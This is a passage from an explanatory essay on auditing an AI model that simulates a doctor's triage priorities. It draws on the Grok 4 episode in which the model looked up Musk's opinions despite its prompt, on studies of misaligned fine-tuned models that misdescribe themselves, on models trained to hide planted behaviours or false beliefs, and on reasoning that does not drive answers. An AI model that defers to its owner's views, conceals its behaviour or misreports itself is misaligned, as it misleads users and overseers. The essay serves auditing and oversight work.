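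An outsider can read a written profile and compare its versions, which gives prompts a reputation for transparency. But the profile shows only what the hospital asked for, and the model may not have followed it.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, Grok 4, a chatbot newly released by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions although its system prompt didn't mention him. In *Grok*, the computer scientist Simon Willison (2025) describes asking it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Its visible reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance could provide context. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

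AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the same behaviour with a question about colonising Mars. According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer referred to Musk's views.

Grok repeated its system prompt to anyone who asked. For controversial questions, the prompt instructed it to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". An outsider who read only the prompt would have concluded that Grok consulted sources from every side.

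xAI gave its explanation on 15 July, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. Willison had guessed much the same four days earlier.

By 13 July xAI had added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not the policy it wanted and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later it added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. An outsider can see from this instruction that xAI had forbidden the behaviour, but would need further testing to find out whether it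 had stopped.

Dr Rao's profile could go wrong in a similar way. If the system prompt names the hospital, the model might fill a gap in her stated priorities with facts or assumptions about the hospital's management. Grok's searches were visible, but a model that followed someone's views from memory would leave no searches to find.

The inspectors would also need to repeat each question and vary its wording. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran several general searches and produced a table of arguments for both sides.

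### Who changed the prompt

xAI's record also shows what published prompts can and can't do. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee and said that the company had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. This is the best argument for open prompts, because outsiders found the problem by reading.

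In May, someone made what xAI called an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to VentureBeat. The company then promised to publish its system prompts so that the public could review every change, CNBC Africa reported. But in July, xAI blamed antisemitic posts partly on a line in the prompt that did not appear in the published history. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, attributed such gaps to manual updating and suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

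A history of versions is therefore only useful if it matches what the model received. Anthropic's archive of its chat prompts goes back to July 2024, and Willison (2026) has used it to compare successive versions. The hospital could go further by storing a fingerprint of the profile with every decision. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint stored with the disputed decision doesn't match the published profile, the inspectors know the model was using something else.

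### Inferring priorities from choices

To find out whether a model acts on its profile, inspectors can work backwards from its choices. Economists call the priorities they infer in this way revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the idea to four diagnosis tasks, including heart disease and fever in children. They asked each model for the probability *p* that a patient was ill. In a separate query, they asked it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Each option has an expected cost:

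Diagnose = (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rule out = *p* × cost of a missed illness

Defer = cost of deferring

The researchers then found the costs that made each model's choices most probable, much as software would fit Dr Rao's logistic rule to her rulings. Only the ratios between the costs matter. The researchers also asked the models what costs they would use.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the probability of illness, *p*, is 20% and a false alarm has a penalty of 1. If the model's stated penalties are 10 for a missed illness and 2 for deferring, the expected penalties are 0.8 for diagnosing the illness, 2.0 for ruling it out and 2.0 for deferring, so the model should diagnose it. If the penalties inferred from its choices are instead 3 and 0.5, the expected penalties are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so it should defer. The inspectors can compare both predictions with what the model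 does.

| Model | Choices that match the costs it reported | Choices that match the fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

Asking the models how bad each error would be in a specific case, rather than in general, hardly helped, with matches of 28% to 60%. The models usually overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

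The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same choices the costs were then used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time, so a rule that always defers would match their choices very well without revealing much about their priorities. Even so, a model's own account of its trade-offs was clearly a poor guide to its choices, at least for these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

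The researchers also told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too far or not far enough. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse. In the emergency-care study described earlier, reasoning models followed a single cost ratio closely, so balancing several costs may be harder.

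Just adding a probability to the prompt also changed the fitted costs, and the models deferred less. Inspectors should therefore present cases in the same form as the hospital does. If they add a survival figure that the hospital's notes don't contain, they may measure different priorities.

For Dr Rao's model, the inspectors would invent several hundred pairs of patients in which survival, dependants and age vary independently. They would ask the model for its survival estimates and its choices in separate queries, then fit a rule. Suppose they get:

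Score = 4.0 × *S* + 0.2 × *D* + 0.01 × (years by which A is younger)

In the model's choices, a dependant then counts as much as 0.2 / 4.0, or five percentage points of survival, and being ten years younger counts as much as 2.5 points. If Dr Rao's profile gives ten points for a dependant and none for age, the model has departed from it on both. The inspectors would next run the same cases without the profile. If a dependant counts for four points in those runs, the profile has raised the weight by only one point, when matching it required a rise of six.

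This audit works for all five methods and doesn't require access to the model's weights. It can also test an explicit rule. In that case, any weight on age must come from the language model's scores or from a final choice that ignores the rule, as happened in one of DecisionFlow's cases. But the fitted rule describes only the kinds of case the inspectors tried, so it could miss a pattern that appears only when, say, a patient is a member of staff.

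### Asking the model about itself

Asking the model whether it ignores age would be much quicker, but this method can fail badly, as Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) show in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned six copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of harmful material, and tested them on 350 questions. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

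The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice picked the aligned AI in all 150 trials. Yet with ten attempts at each question, the copy trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions, the one trained on bad security advice to 97%, and the one trained on bad legal advice to 92%. When the insecure-code copy was shown one of its harmful answers beside an alternative, it identified its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

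Other ways of asking did reveal a difference. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, the three copies rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original model rated itself 0.04. But an inspector who relied only on the choice between two descriptions would have passed all three copies.

A model's self-report may be accurate without coming from self-knowledge. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can call itself malicious simply because such a character would. A model playing Dr Rao might likewise say that it ignores age because she would say that about herself, whether or not age affects its decisions about patients.

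Training might make self-reports more reliable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes fine-tuning many copies of a model to have known behaviours, then training a single extra adapter that makes each copy describe its own. The hospital could try this with adapters for invented doctors whose priorities it has chosen. It would have to test the result on doctors left out of training before trusting the model's reports about Dr Rao.

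The reasoning a model writes before a decision is more specific than a general self-description, but it isn't necessarily what produced the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting one step of their reasoning at a time. If the answer stayed the same, the step wasn't necessary. Most general-purpose models almost always gave the same answer, whichever step was deleted. o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason using reinforcement learning, needed 74% to 88% of its steps on five of six tasks, but only 24% on the sixth, medical questions.

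A reasoning step can be unnecessary without being false, since a capable model may be able to fill the gap or may not need to reason about an easy question. But the medical result is a reason not to assume that a paragraph about survival and dependants shows how the model made its decision. The inspectors could test the paragraph by changing the facts it cites. If it gives the mother's children as the reason for choosing her, removing them from the notes should change the choice, provided the case was close.

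### Comparing a model before and after training

For adapters, which nobody can read directly, researchers have developed tools that compare a fine-tuned model with the original, an approach called model diffing.

One of the simplest methods needs only the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, ran a model on ordinary web text before and after fine-tuning and counted which tokens the fine-tuning had boosted most often. They tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, and then to hide them. The boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" pointed to the belief that recipes score better if they contain chocolate.

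However, the list of boosted words gives only topics. For Dr Rao's adapter, it might include "children" without showing whether children count for or against a patient, or by how much. The choice experiment can measure that, so the list would be more useful for finding considerations that nobody had thought to test.

Other tools compare activations. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognisable theme such as sarcasm. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that the field's effects would largely cancel out. In all four models they studied, harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass a model's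 restrictions, and weakened features for refusal and safety.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers steered a well-behaved model with the candidates. About a fifth made it misaligned. The strongest produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. But the features that had changed most in training were no more likely to have this effect, so ranking features by how much they changed doesn't show which ones caused the behaviour. Dr Rao could run an equivalent test by comparing her adapter with one trained on a colleague's rulings, then steering with the features that differ to see whether the model's choices change.

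Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features to their origins. The companies behind the four models have not published their training data, so the researchers searched a million web documents from a similar public collection for those that activated each feature most strongly. Many were about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to questions. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same material did cause it, in up to 10% of responses. The researchers can therefore identify the kind of text a trait resembles, but cannot prove from this search where the trait came from.

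The hospital can trace decisions to her rulings more directly because it has only 40 of them. If the rulings are few-shot examples in the prompt, it can delete one at a time and see whether the disputed decision changes. If it trained an adapter on them, it would have to retrain the adapter without each ruling, several times for each one because training is partly random. Either test can miss a ruling's influence if a similar ruling remains and has the same effect.

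Three papers give reasons for caution about model diffing in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a change in features is hard to attribute to the fine-tuning itself. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some apparent differences between models come partly from how researchers trained the comparison tool. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the published results of several leading methods cannot be compared with one another.

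A newer technique describes activation differences in plain English, which would be easier for inspectors to use. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied it to models trained to conceal a secret word and recovered the word from most of them. On models with emergent misalignment, the technique did better than a method that uses only the models' answers, but worse than the best diffing methods.

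*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of auditing tools so far, gives little reason to rely only on tools that read or change a model's activations. An AI investigator examined 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it had learned not to admit, and could make ten guesses per model. It succeeded 35.5% of the time by chatting and 58.0% with its best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. The activation tools did worse than this one. They helped somewhat with models trained on documents describing a behaviour, but hardly at all with models trained on examples of it, which is how the hospital would train Dr Rao's adapter. Her adapter should be easier to audit, though, because it would not have learned to hide anything.

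### What the hospital should keep

For every decision, the hospital should store the exact text the model received, the model's version and settings, its full output, any records it opened or searched, and the name of whoever approved or overruled the decision. It should also keep Dr Rao's original rulings, since they are better evidence of her judgment than any simulation of her. Each method also requires storing a few more items.

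| Method | Additional records |
|---|---|
| Written profile | Every version, with its author, date, fingerprint and Dr Rao's approval |
| Few-shot examples | The rulings shown for each decision, in order, and how the software chose them |
| Adapter | The training data and settings, the adapter's fingerprint, and a copy of the original model |
| Steering vector | The contrasting texts, vector, layer and strength, and the latest calibration |
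| Explicit rule | The weights and code, the scores for each decision, and any corrections to them |

With a commercial model, parts of this record may be unavailable. The supplier may place its own instructions above the hospital's without publishing them, and once it withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the disputed case. The hospital can reduce the second problem by running the inspectors' test cases before the model goes into use and storing the results. If it uses a model with downloadable weights, it can keep the whole system and let the inspectors rerun the two patients' cases.
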